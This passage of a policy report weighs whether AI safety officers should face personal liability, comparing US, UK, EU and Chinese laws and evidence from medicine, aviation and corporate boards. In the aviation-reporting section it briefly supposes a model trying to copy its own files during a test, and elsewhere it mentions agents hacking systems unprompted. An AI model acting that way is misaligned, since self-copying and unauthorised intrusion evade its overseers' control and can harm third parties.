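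Roll Call describes Hawley's plan as making AI firms liable for reckless design. Murphy went further and suggested that executives could face prison if their products caused damage, according to 葉. A safety officer's liability would depend on whether "developer" includes the people who work for one. If it does, a safety officer could go to prison for a failure of care. If it covers only companies, prosecutors would have to show that an executive helped to commit the company's offence, and complicity usually requires intent. Congress should settle this in the definitions rather than leave it to the first trial.

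#### Existing law, lawsuits and strict liability

Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that the White House wants to rely on lawsuits to keep AI safe and is reluctant to add new rules, but that experts doubt US law covers agents that act on their own. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that hacking laws often require proof of intent because legislators wrote them for human criminals. If an agent breaks into a hospital's computers and no human meant it to, there may be nobody to convict.

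Civil law looks more promising. Ohm told senators that state tort law and the Federal Trade Commission's ban on unfair and deceptive practices could both be used to hold companies accountable. He praised the common law as "flexible and adaptable", but urged Congress to make AI developers strictly liable.

Existing law does not necessarily protect individuals, so an administration that wanted to shield safety staff from liability would need a new rule. In general, an employee who carelessly injures someone can be sued personally, even if her employer is also liable. That principle allowed the wrongful-death suit against OpenAI to name twenty unidentified employees and investors. A safety officer could argue that her duty was to her employer and not to strangers, but courts have not yet settled the question for her profession.

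Other proposals concentrate on the company:

- Lori Trahan, a Democrat who also sponsors the FRONTIER Act, has proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, as reported by Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.
- The AI LEAD Act, from Hawley and the Democrat Dick Durbin, would classify AI systems as products so that people could bring product-liability claims against the companies, according to Sen. Hawley's office's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*.
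- In September 2026, senators discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

The senators' proposed duty of care would apply to the company, but it would help most with personal liability later. Developers would have to show the government what they considered reasonable, and officials could compare their answers. Courts currently have no such record to use when judging an individual safety officer.

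### A FINRA for AI

Some people want the AI industry to have its own regulator, modelled on FINRA, which regulates individuals as well as firms. Most people who sell securities for a brokerage must register with FINRA and pass an exam. It can fine, suspend or bar them, and a barred broker cannot move to another member firm. The public can look up a broker's disciplinary history online.

Proposals for AI tend to copy the private regulator but not the register of individuals. California's 2025 bill SB 813 would have let private bodies certify developers and given certified companies some protection in court. The FRONTIER Act's verifiers would also be private bodies under government supervision. Applicants for a verifier's licence would have to describe their assessors' technical qualifications, but the licence would belong to the organisation. Neither proposal would register developers' safety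 officers or let anyone bar them from the role.

Senior safety staff move between OpenAI and Anthropic. A fine would not stop an officer who had falsified test results at one company from taking a safety post at the other, but a ban recorded in a register would.

Copying FINRA too closely would be risky, however. FINRA has thousands of member firms, so no single firm has much influence over who loses a licence, but each frontier developer would have a lot of influence over a similar body for AI. The government, or at least a panel without an industry majority, should therefore hold the power to bar people, and the officer should be able to appeal to a court.

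### Britain's designated officer and its named managers

A UK bill proposes a role closer to a safety officer. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, reintroduced his Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill in March 2025 as a private member's bill, without government support. It would require any business that develops, deploys or uses AI to designate an AI officer. The officer would ensure that the business used AI safely, ethically and without bias or discrimination. Larger companies would name the officer in their annual reports.

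The bill covers too many businesses and specifies too little for frontier developers. A hairdresser who answered emails with a chatbot would need an AI officer on the same terms as Google DeepMind. The officer's duty to "ensure" safe use sounds absolute, but the bill gives her no right to stop a release, no budget, no access to the board and no protection from dismissal. It requires no qualifications. It also leaves offences and penalties to later regulations, so an officer could not tell from the bill what she would be risking. Britain's banking rules, by contrast, assign responsibility according to who controls each activity.

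Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 already exposes named technology executives to prosecution. The communications regulator, Ofcom, can demand information from an online platform and require it to name the senior manager responsible for the answer. The manager commits a crime if the company does not comply and she failed to take all reasonable steps to prevent that. The more serious information offences, such as knowingly giving Ofcom false information, carry up to two years in prison.

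After a rebellion by Conservative MPs in January 2023, Parliament also made executives liable to prosecution if they consent to or connive in their company's defiance of certain Ofcom decisions on child safety. As with the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders, a regulator must first tell the company what to do, so executives do not face prison merely because a child came to harm on their platform.

Ofcom does not appear to have prosecuted a named manager under the UK's Online Safety Act yet. In October 2025 it fined the American message board 4chan £20,000 for not responding to its information requests, and the company refused to pay. The case shows how hard it can be to enforce a national law against people who live abroad. The Act covers chatbots only in part, because Parliament designed it for search engines and services where users share content.

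The power to demand the name of a responsible person would still work well for AI. A government institute that wanted the results of a dangerous-capability test could require the developer to name the person responsible for handing them over. That person would have a strong personal reason to make sure the answer was complete, because she could be prosecuted if it was untruthful. She would not be risking prosecution over the safety of the model itself.

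### Europe's company fines and China's personal ones

The European Union's AI Act fines providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for intentional or negligent breaches. Neither the Act nor the EU Code of Practice sets fines for their staff. For a company of Google's size, 3% of turnover is far more than the maximum fine under any American AI law, so Europe is relying on the board to put pressure on staff.

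China fines both the company and the people it considers directly responsible. In July 2022 its internet regulator fined the ride-hailing company Didi 8.026 billion yuan for breaking laws on network security and personal data. It also fined the chief executive, Cheng Wei, and the president, Jean Liu, 1 million yuan each (then about $150,000). Didi's fine was about 8,000 times each executive's, a much larger ratio than between the fines for TSB and Abarca.

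Amendments to China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, raised the maximum personal fine to 1 million yuan for breaches with especially grave consequences. The company can be fined up to 10 million yuan for the same breach. The amendments also added an article on AI that provides for research support and stronger risk monitoring. Violations of China's 2023 rules on generative AI are punishable under this law and the data protection laws, so an executive at a Chinese AI developer could face the same kind of personal fine.

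The phrase "directly responsible" covers the manager in charge and other staff involved, and the regulator decides afterwards who they are. Companies therefore can't choose a convenient person to name in advance, as they can in South Korea. But a safety officer also can't know whether the regulator will hold her responsible for a release she opposed. There seems to be no good study of whether these fines changed how Chinese executives behave. A 1 million yuan fine is unlikely to have troubled Didi's founders much, though being singled out by the state may have worried them more.

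### Who should carry the penalty?

The American penalties for companies are too small to hurt much, which supports fines based on turnover, as in Europe, at least as much as it supports punishing executives. At the FRONTIER Act's ordinary rate of $1 million a day, a year-long violation would cost Anthropic about 0.02% of its $1.5 trillion value. Murphy's threat of prison is easier to justify for a disaster that would ruin the company.

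Ohm's strict liability has a practical advantage over all the personal schemes because a court would not have to decide what a competent safety officer would have done in a field with few standards. The court would decide what the model did, whether it caused the harm and how much damage followed, and leave the company to deal with its own staff. Causation would still be hard to determine when a user or another company's software was also involved.

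Criminal liability for the company alone is a less convincing compromise. US law generally convicts a company through the acts and intentions of someone who works for it, so the same problem arises when AI agents hack without anyone telling them to. Congress could create an offence based on poor safeguards, but the punishment would still be mostly money, which a civil court can award without proof beyond reasonable doubt. A conviction does carry more stigma and can lead to the loss of government contracts, although the government may hesitate to cut off a developer whose models it depends on.

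Several Republicans at the September hearing worried more about falling behind China. Rick Scott stressed the need to stay competitive, and Joni Ernst said the country must keep innovating. Their concern carries some weight against rules that delay a release while lawyers argue over what was reasonable, but almost none against punishing an executive who lies about a test, because the lie doesn't help American researchers. China also already imposes personal fines, so competition with it is an odd reason to reject them.

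| Instrument | Status | Who is named | Standard | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047, June 2024 text | Perjury clause dropped in August 2024, bill vetoed in September | Technology chief or someone more senior signs | Knowing falsehood | Up to four years in prison for perjury |
| California SB 53 | In force | Nobody | False statements excused if in good faith and reasonable | Company pays up to $1 million |
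| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Takes effect January 2027 | Three contacts | Same as California for false statements | Company pays up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in the House | Three contacts; outside auditors and verifiers sign | Wilful breach of an emergency order, for individuals | Up to ten years in prison and $1 million |
| Hawley–Murphy bill | Introduced in the Senate | Nobody | For developers, lack of reasonable safeguards | Civil and criminal liability, unclear for executives |
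| Lord Holmes's bill | Not passed | AI officer | Duty to "ensure" safe use | Left to regulations |
| UK Online Safety Act | In force | Senior manager, if Ofcom asks | All reasonable steps to answer Ofcom | Fine, or up to two years in prison for some offences |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | In force | Nobody | Intent or negligence | Company pays up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| China's Cybersecurity Law | Amended version in force | Whoever the regulator finds directly responsible | Responsibility for the breach | Individual pays up to 1 million yuan |

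## How liability affects reporting, care and willingness to do the job

Most of the evidence so far comes from before-and-after comparisons, like those around the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, or from surveys of people who worry about being sued. Neither method can isolate the effect of personal liability. Some research on doctors, pilots and company directors comes closer, because it compares people who faced legal consequences with similar people who did not, or follows a profession while its exposure to liability changed.

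### Doctors whose patients could not sue

Doctors practise defensive medicine when they order tests or treatment mainly to protect themselves from a lawsuit. *Defensive Medicine in Israel* (Asher, Greenberg-Dotan and colleagues, 2012) reports a survey of 889 Israeli specialists, in which 60% said they practised defensively and 40% said they regarded every patient as a potential lawsuit. But a doctor who orders one such test a year can truthfully say yes, so the survey doesn't show how much the fear of lawsuits changes treatment. The surveys of security chiefs and compliance officers have the same weakness.

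Comparisons between places or laws also make it hard to isolate the effect of liability. *Association of physician malpractice claims rates with admissions for low-risk chest pain* found that emergency departments admitted more patients with low-risk chest pain in states where malpractice claims were common. Fear of lawsuits may be the reason, but those states also differ in other ways. *Does patient behaviour drive physicians to practice defensive medicine?* points out that legislators may change liability rules because care is already poor. It is then hard to tell whether the rules affected care or poor care led to the rules.

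The economists Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber found a much better comparison in the US Military Health System. *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), from the National Bureau of Economic Research, describes their study, which used the records of nearly 12 million people from 2003 to 2013. Active-duty service members treated by military doctors on a base could not sue for malpractice. Their families and retired service members could sue, even when treated at the same hospital, and so could active-duty patients who went to a civilian hospital under contract.

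Base hospitals may treat all patients differently from the way civilian hospitals do, so Frakes and Gruber corrected for this using family members, who could sue in either setting. To use invented figures, if active-duty patients received 8% less care on base than off it and family members received 3% less, the 3% would reflect differences between the hospitals, and the remaining five percentage points would reflect active-duty patients' inability to sue. As a check, Frakes and Gruber looked at closures of base hospitals, which moved many active-duty patients to civilian hospitals, where they could sue.

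Both methods gave about the same answer. Inpatients who could not sue received about 5% less care and 22% less diagnostic testing. Frakes and Gruber found no evidence that these patients had more deaths or readmissions, though they did not consider this conclusive. Much of the extra testing given to patients who could sue seems to have protected doctors without helping the patients.

A military doctor who treats a service member's spouse on base does not pay the damages if the spouse sues, because the claim is against the government. The doctor still risks an internal review and a mark on their professional record. That risk is apparently enough to change which tests the doctor orders, so fully indemnifying a safety officer may still leave much of liability's effect on their behaviour.

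The study has limits even within medicine. Military doctors are more likely than others to earn a salary, so they have less to gain from ordering tests, and service members are healthier than most patients. The most likely lesson for AI is that liability would lead to more testing. How much of the extra testing would be wasted depends on how much a developer already does. One more scan adds little in a hospital that scans almost everyone, but a second week of tests could find a lot if the first evaluation lasted only a week, as Florida alleges GPT-4o's did. But doctors know fairly well which tests are useful, while a safety officer often doesn't and might choose the ones that would look best in court.

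### Judging the decision or the result

In 1999, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed many psychology experiments on people who knew they would have to justify a decision. They found that having to justify a decision often fails to make people think more carefully. It works best when people know about it before they make up their minds, and when the audience is well informed, wants accuracy and has not revealed its own opinion. People who have already committed themselves tend to look for reasons why they were right, and people who know what the audience thinks tend to agree with it.

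The review also found that people think more carefully when they expect to be asked how they reached a decision than when they expect to be asked only about the outcome. Britain's reasonable-steps standard is closer to the first kind of accountability than liability without fault is, since the PRA faulted Abarca for what he failed to ask his supplier.

Most of these experiments used students. *Do the Right Thing* tested the professional staff of several advertising agencies in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. When held accountable, they sometimes preferred information that would be acceptable to the people they answered to over the most accurate information. A safety officer who answers only to a chief executive in a hurry to launch would be under similar pressure. The threat of a court case means she may also have to justify her decision to people with no stake in the launch date,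 but by the time they question her, she will have spent months defending it.

Later work makes it less clear that judging people on process is better than judging them on outcomes. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, a review chapter, criticises the earlier experiments for ignoring what staff think accountability rules show about their evaluators' opinion of them. For example, a long checklist can suggest to staff that management does not trust their judgement.

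*Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* reports a ten-month forecasting tournament that randomly assigned more than a thousand people to answer for their methods, their results, both or neither. Forecasters who answered for results were more accurate than those who answered for methods, and the gap grew over time, but those who answered for methods shared their knowledge more effectively. The group that answered for both was more accurate than the methods group and better at sharing knowledge than the results group.

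Forecasters could learn from their results because they regularly found out whether they had been right. A safety officer might carelessly release ten dangerous models and see no disaster, so judging her by results would teach her very little and would mostly punish bad luck. Her employer or a regulator could give her earlier feedback, for example by asking her to predict whether outside testers will get past a safeguard within three months and including her record of such predictions in her annual review. None of these experiments threatened anyone with prison or the loss of their savings, so they are better evidence of how people think under scrutiny than of how they behave under threat.

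### Reporting near misses in aviation

Airliners rarely crash, so aviation regulators depend on people reporting things that nearly went wrong. Marc Baumgartner, when he was president of the international federation of air traffic controllers, contrasted this with road safety, where serious accidents are so common that researchers get their data without anyone having to report (quoted by FlightGlobal, an aviation news site). AI developers also have few disasters to learn from, but people may be reluctant to report near misses because doing so often means admitting their own mistakes.

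In the 1990s, Danish pilots sent reports to the aviation authority with no guarantee that it would keep them secret or that prosecutors would not use them. In 1997 the authority had to reveal the contents of some reports under freedom of information law, and in 1998 it received half as many reports as in 1996, according to the Civil Aviation Administration, Denmark (2007). The authority mentions no new penalties in those years, so publicity alone may have been enough to discourage reporting.

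In August 2001 a new Danish law made reporting compulsory, stopped the aviation authority from disclosing reports, and stopped prosecutors from using a report against the person who filed it. Anyone who breaks the confidentiality rule commits an offence, according to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark*. The scheme covers events that may have affected safety but did not lead to an accident or a formal aircraft incident, so a pilot cannot use it to escape responsibility for a crash.

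Denmark described the results in *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a paper for ICAO, the UN's aviation agency. Reports about flight operations rose by more than 75%. Of the 3,617 reports the authority received in 2002, roughly 870 (about 24%) concerned air traffic control. Many of these were of a kind nobody had reported before. The reports also revealed many situations in which an aircraft or vehicle could have strayed onto a runway, and the authority and air traffic services acted on them.

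It is hard to say how much of this increase came from immunity, because staff also had to report by law and a controller who kept quiet now risked prosecution. Denmark was also describing its own reform, two years after it began, and counted reports rather than accidents avoided. A Dutch case provides some evidence that prosecution discourages reporting. Police in the Netherlands prosecuted three controllers in 2000 over a 1998 runway incident at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport, and the Dutch air traffic agency said that its controllers then reported less, according to FlightGlobal. The agency had an interest in discouraging such prosecutions.

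Safety can improve without more reporting. An independent study for Eurocontrol, which coordinates European air traffic, found that air traffic management safety had improved in every respect except reporting and data sharing, as FlightGlobal also reported. Eurocontrol attributed the lack of improvement in those two areas to weak legal protection for people who report. But part of the overall improvement was better compliance with Eurocontrol's own safety rules, which is weaker evidence of safety than fewer collisions would be.

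Evidence from hospitals suggests that fear is only part of the reason people don't report incidents. In 2012 the inspector general of the US health department found that hospital staff had reported only about 14% of the events that harmed a sample of Medicare patients. Most of the others went unreported because staff did not think they had to report that kind of event, which immunity does not change.

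Staff at an AI developer would probably have the same trouble deciding what to report. If a model tries to copy its own files during a test, one engineer may consider it a serious warning and another a quirk of the test. A law that protected both of them would still need to specify which events to report.

The Danish bargain suits engineers better than safety officers. An engineer who left a test environment connected to the internet could report it and keep her job, and other engineers could then check their own test environments. A safety officer more often reports on other people's work, and her main fear is usually her employer's reaction. NASA's *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems* argues that people will generally share what they know if they can stay anonymous and the information cannot be used to discipline them. But AI development is a small industry, and it would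 be harder to keep someone anonymous at a developer where five people saw the test than among thousands of pilots.

### The Kangmei judgment and the directors who quit

Kangmei Pharmaceutical, a Chinese maker of traditional medicines, overstated its cash by up to 88.7 billion yuan between 2016 and 2018. In November 2021 a Guangzhou court ordered it to pay 52,037 investors 2.459 billion yuan (about $385 million). The court also held five independent directors, part-time board members from outside the company, jointly liable for up to 369 million yuan of this (Lin 2026, *Corporate Scandals and Law Reforms in China*). Three were liable for up to 10% of the total compensation and two for up to 5%, depending on which false reports they had endorsed (Glass Lewis, *China's Independent Director System Faces Reforms*).

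Most independent directors of Chinese listed companies earned no more than 100,000 yuan a year (about $14,000), so 10% of the award equalled at least 2,460 years' pay. Under Chinese securities law, the directors were liable unless they could prove they were not at fault, the same reversal of the burden of proof that Britain dropped for its bankers. Critics complained that the court had held part-time outsiders to the same standard as full-time executives. Lin also reports that Kangmei repaid all its creditors in full through a bankruptcy reorganisation the following month, so the five probably paid far less than the amount they were held liable for.

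Fortune's *A Chinese court fined five independent directors hundreds of millions of dollars* (2021), whose headline overstates the sum, reported that some directors at other companies resigned within ten days of the ruling. *Outside Directors of Chinese Firms Are Getting Hard to Find* (Liao, 2021) reported that companies were struggling to replace them. Resignations were more common at companies that regulators had recently punished or questioned.

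It is less certain how many people left because of the judgment. Zhang and Li (2024), in *Do the unusual resignations of independent directors affect auditors’ professional judgment?*, found unusual resignations at 13% of 3,469 listed companies in 2021. But they counted the whole year, and the court ruled only in mid-November. They also found that auditors charged companies with such resignations more but did not take significantly longer over the audit. Time is a crude measure of effort, but the auditors seem to have charged for the risk and done little to reduce it.

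#### Who leaves, and who replaces them

The judgment followed a new securities law that had raised the penalties for directors of companies that misreport. *Exodus* (Beneish, Lu and colleagues, 2022) puts the increase at 17-fold and calculates how it should affect a director whose pay stays the same. She will keep the job only if the chance of a penalty multiplied by its size is less than what the job is worth to her. If the penalty becomes 17 times larger, the highest chance she will accept becomes 17 times smaller, falling, for example, from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,700.

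As this predicts, resignations rose most at companies that were more likely to misreport and at those that paid directors less. *The Economics of Independent Director Exit and Voice*, a later version of the research presented by Yang, adds that directors often objected to financial proposals before resigning, and that share prices fell when they left. Their replacements seemed less able to monitor the company. Investors therefore learned something from the resignations, but the riskiest companies ended up with weaker boards.

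India's 2013 company law provides a cleaner test because it made independent directors personally liable when executives already were. In *Does Personal Liability Deter Individuals from Serving as Independent Directors?*, Naaraayanan and Meisner Nielsen (2021) followed companies on India's main stock exchange from 2009 to 2016. In the year the liability began, the share of independent directors leaving their boards rose from 10.2% to 13.9%. Turnover among executives on the same boards did not change significantly.

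A year later the figure had fallen to 8.6%, so some of the people who left may only have gone sooner than planned. But those who quit were also less likely to join another board. Directors were more likely to leave companies that had broken stock exchange rules, were hard to monitor or paid badly. Experts in accounting, finance and law left in greater numbers, as did people with doctorates and directors who had been missing meetings. Attendance improved among those who stayed.

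Investors seem to have thought the losses outweighed the gains. When a company replaced a director, its share price reacted worse after the reform than before it, by a difference of 1.16% of the company's value. This estimate is only weakly significant, and directors appointed after the reform had much the same qualifications as those appointed before it. India also changed other board rules around the same time, including requiring at least one woman on each board. Naaraayanan and Meisner Nielsen excluded the directors and companies that these rules affected most and still found higher turnover. They could not rule out that attendance improved because companies had raised their meeting fees.

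Protection from liability may attract good people and also make them less careful. A 1999 US court ruling made it harder for shareholders to sue companies in some western states. Masulis, Shen and Zou (2019) found in *Director Liability Protection and the Quality of Independent Directors* that companies then recruited better directors, though only among certain candidates. But when Nevada reduced the liability of directors and officers in 2001, companies there lost value and had to correct their accounts more often, according to earlier research that Naaraayanan and Meisner Nielsen cite.

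#### Did the directors who stayed object more?

China requires listed companies to publish how each director votes, which makes it unusually easy to observe how directors monitor management. In *Directors’ Incentives from Potential Regulatory Penalties*, Ding, Lin and colleagues (2021) used 878,193 board proposals at 3,728 companies from 2004 to 2019 to study what an independent director does after a regulator penalises someone she has served with on another board. They compared her with colleagues on her current board who had no such connection but faced the same management and law.

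The connected directors became twice as likely to vote against management, and the effect lasted for several years. It was stronger if the two directors had similar professional backgrounds or if the company was itself at risk of a penalty. This is some of the best evidence that a personal penalty can make other people speak up. But dissent was very rare to begin with. At least one director objected or abstained on only 2,394 proposals, or 0.27% of the total, so even connected directors almost never opposed management. The study also doesn't establish that the proposals they opposed were bad.

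Full-time AI safety officers have more to lose by resigning than these directors, because they would give up their main salary, while board fees were usually a sideline. But they also have better alternatives. Specialists who can test frontier models could move to research jobs that the law does not cover, perhaps at the same company, and senior people have already left AI safety posts for that kind of work even without any threat of liability. If safety officers behave like the directors in China and India, they will be most likely to leave the developers that take the most risks and listen to them least, and those companies will have few candidates to replace them.

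China soon softened its rules, introducing an exemption in 2022 for directors who miss a problem outside their own field, provided that they took care and sought professional advice. More companies also sought insurance for their directors and officers. By 20 February 2022, 32 listed companies had announced plans to buy it, more than three times as many as in the same period of 2021, according to the International Bar Association's *First Chinese special representative securities action spikes demand* (2022). That was still a tiny fraction of China's listed companies.

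### Should she write it down?

A simple calculation shows how the same penalty can either encourage or discourage a written warning. All the numbers are invented. A safety officer finds a danger in a model and expects management to release it whatever she says. There is a 5% chance of a serious incident. If she is blamed for it, she will lose $2 million. Her expected loss is

*p* × *b* × *L*

where *p* is the chance of an incident, *b* the chance that she is blamed if one happens, and *L* the penalty.

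Suppose first that investigators treat a warning as proof that she knew. Her chance of being blamed after an incident is 20% if she says nothing and 60% if she writes a warning. The expected cost to her of silence is then 5% × 20% × $2 million, or $20,000, and that of a warning is $60,000, so she is $40,000 better off saying nothing. She might still write the warning in the hope that management will listen. But to leave her better off, it would have to prevent more than two-thirds of incidents, cutting the chance of one from 5% to below 1.7%.

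If the law instead protects officers who report a danger, the same officer, facing the same danger and penalty, might have a 5% chance of being blamed with a warning on file and a 50% chance without one. Writing the warning would then cut her expected loss from $50,000 to $5,000, a gain of $45,000.

Indemnity and weak enforcement shrink both effects. The table shows how writing the warning changes the safety officer's expected loss if the company pays 90% of any penalty, if the authorities collect a penalty in only one in twenty cases where she is to blame, and if both are true.

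| Situation | Warning counts against her | Warning protects her |
|---|---|---|
| Full penalty, always collected | $40,000 more | $45,000 less |
| Company pays 90% | $4,000 more | $4,500 less |
| Collected one time in twenty | $2,000 more | $2,250 less |
| Both | $200 more | $225 less |

When the amounts are this small, the officer's relationship with her boss matters more than the law. If an unwelcome memo would cost her $10,000 in bonuses, the protective rule gives her enough reason to write it without softening it, unless the company pays 90% of the penalty. Indemnity does harm under the protective rule but helps under a rule that discourages reporting, because it removes most of her reason to keep quiet.

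The calculation counts only money. The military doctors changed their behaviour without having to pay damages, and the 1998 fall in Danish reports followed publicity rather than a fine, so an officer may react to being named even if she is fully indemnified. The Chinese voting records suggest that people also judge the chance of enforcement by what happens to colleagues they know. After one prosecution, a safety officer might act as if that chance were far higher than one in twenty.

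Real rules fall between these two. The SEC quoted Brown's own warnings in its SolarWinds case against him, but it left Pennant's compliance chief alone because he had asked for help. In *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors*, Jiang and Wan found that Chinese directors who had voted against management later faced a lower risk of sanctions and won more seats on other boards. That suggests that objecting can protect people, although directors who object may also be more careful in general. Other research on China found that directors who objected publicly went on to lose board seats, so objecting may have protected them from regulators but not from employers.

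A rule that protects the officer whenever she sends a warning would encourage her to send too many. In this example, a memo that takes ten minutes to write would save her $900 even if the danger had only a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing an incident. She would send dozens, much as doctors order extra tests, and the board would have trouble finding the memo about the danger with a 5% chance. The law could limit this by protecting her only if she describes a specific danger, estimates how likely it is and gets the warning to someone with the power to stop the release.
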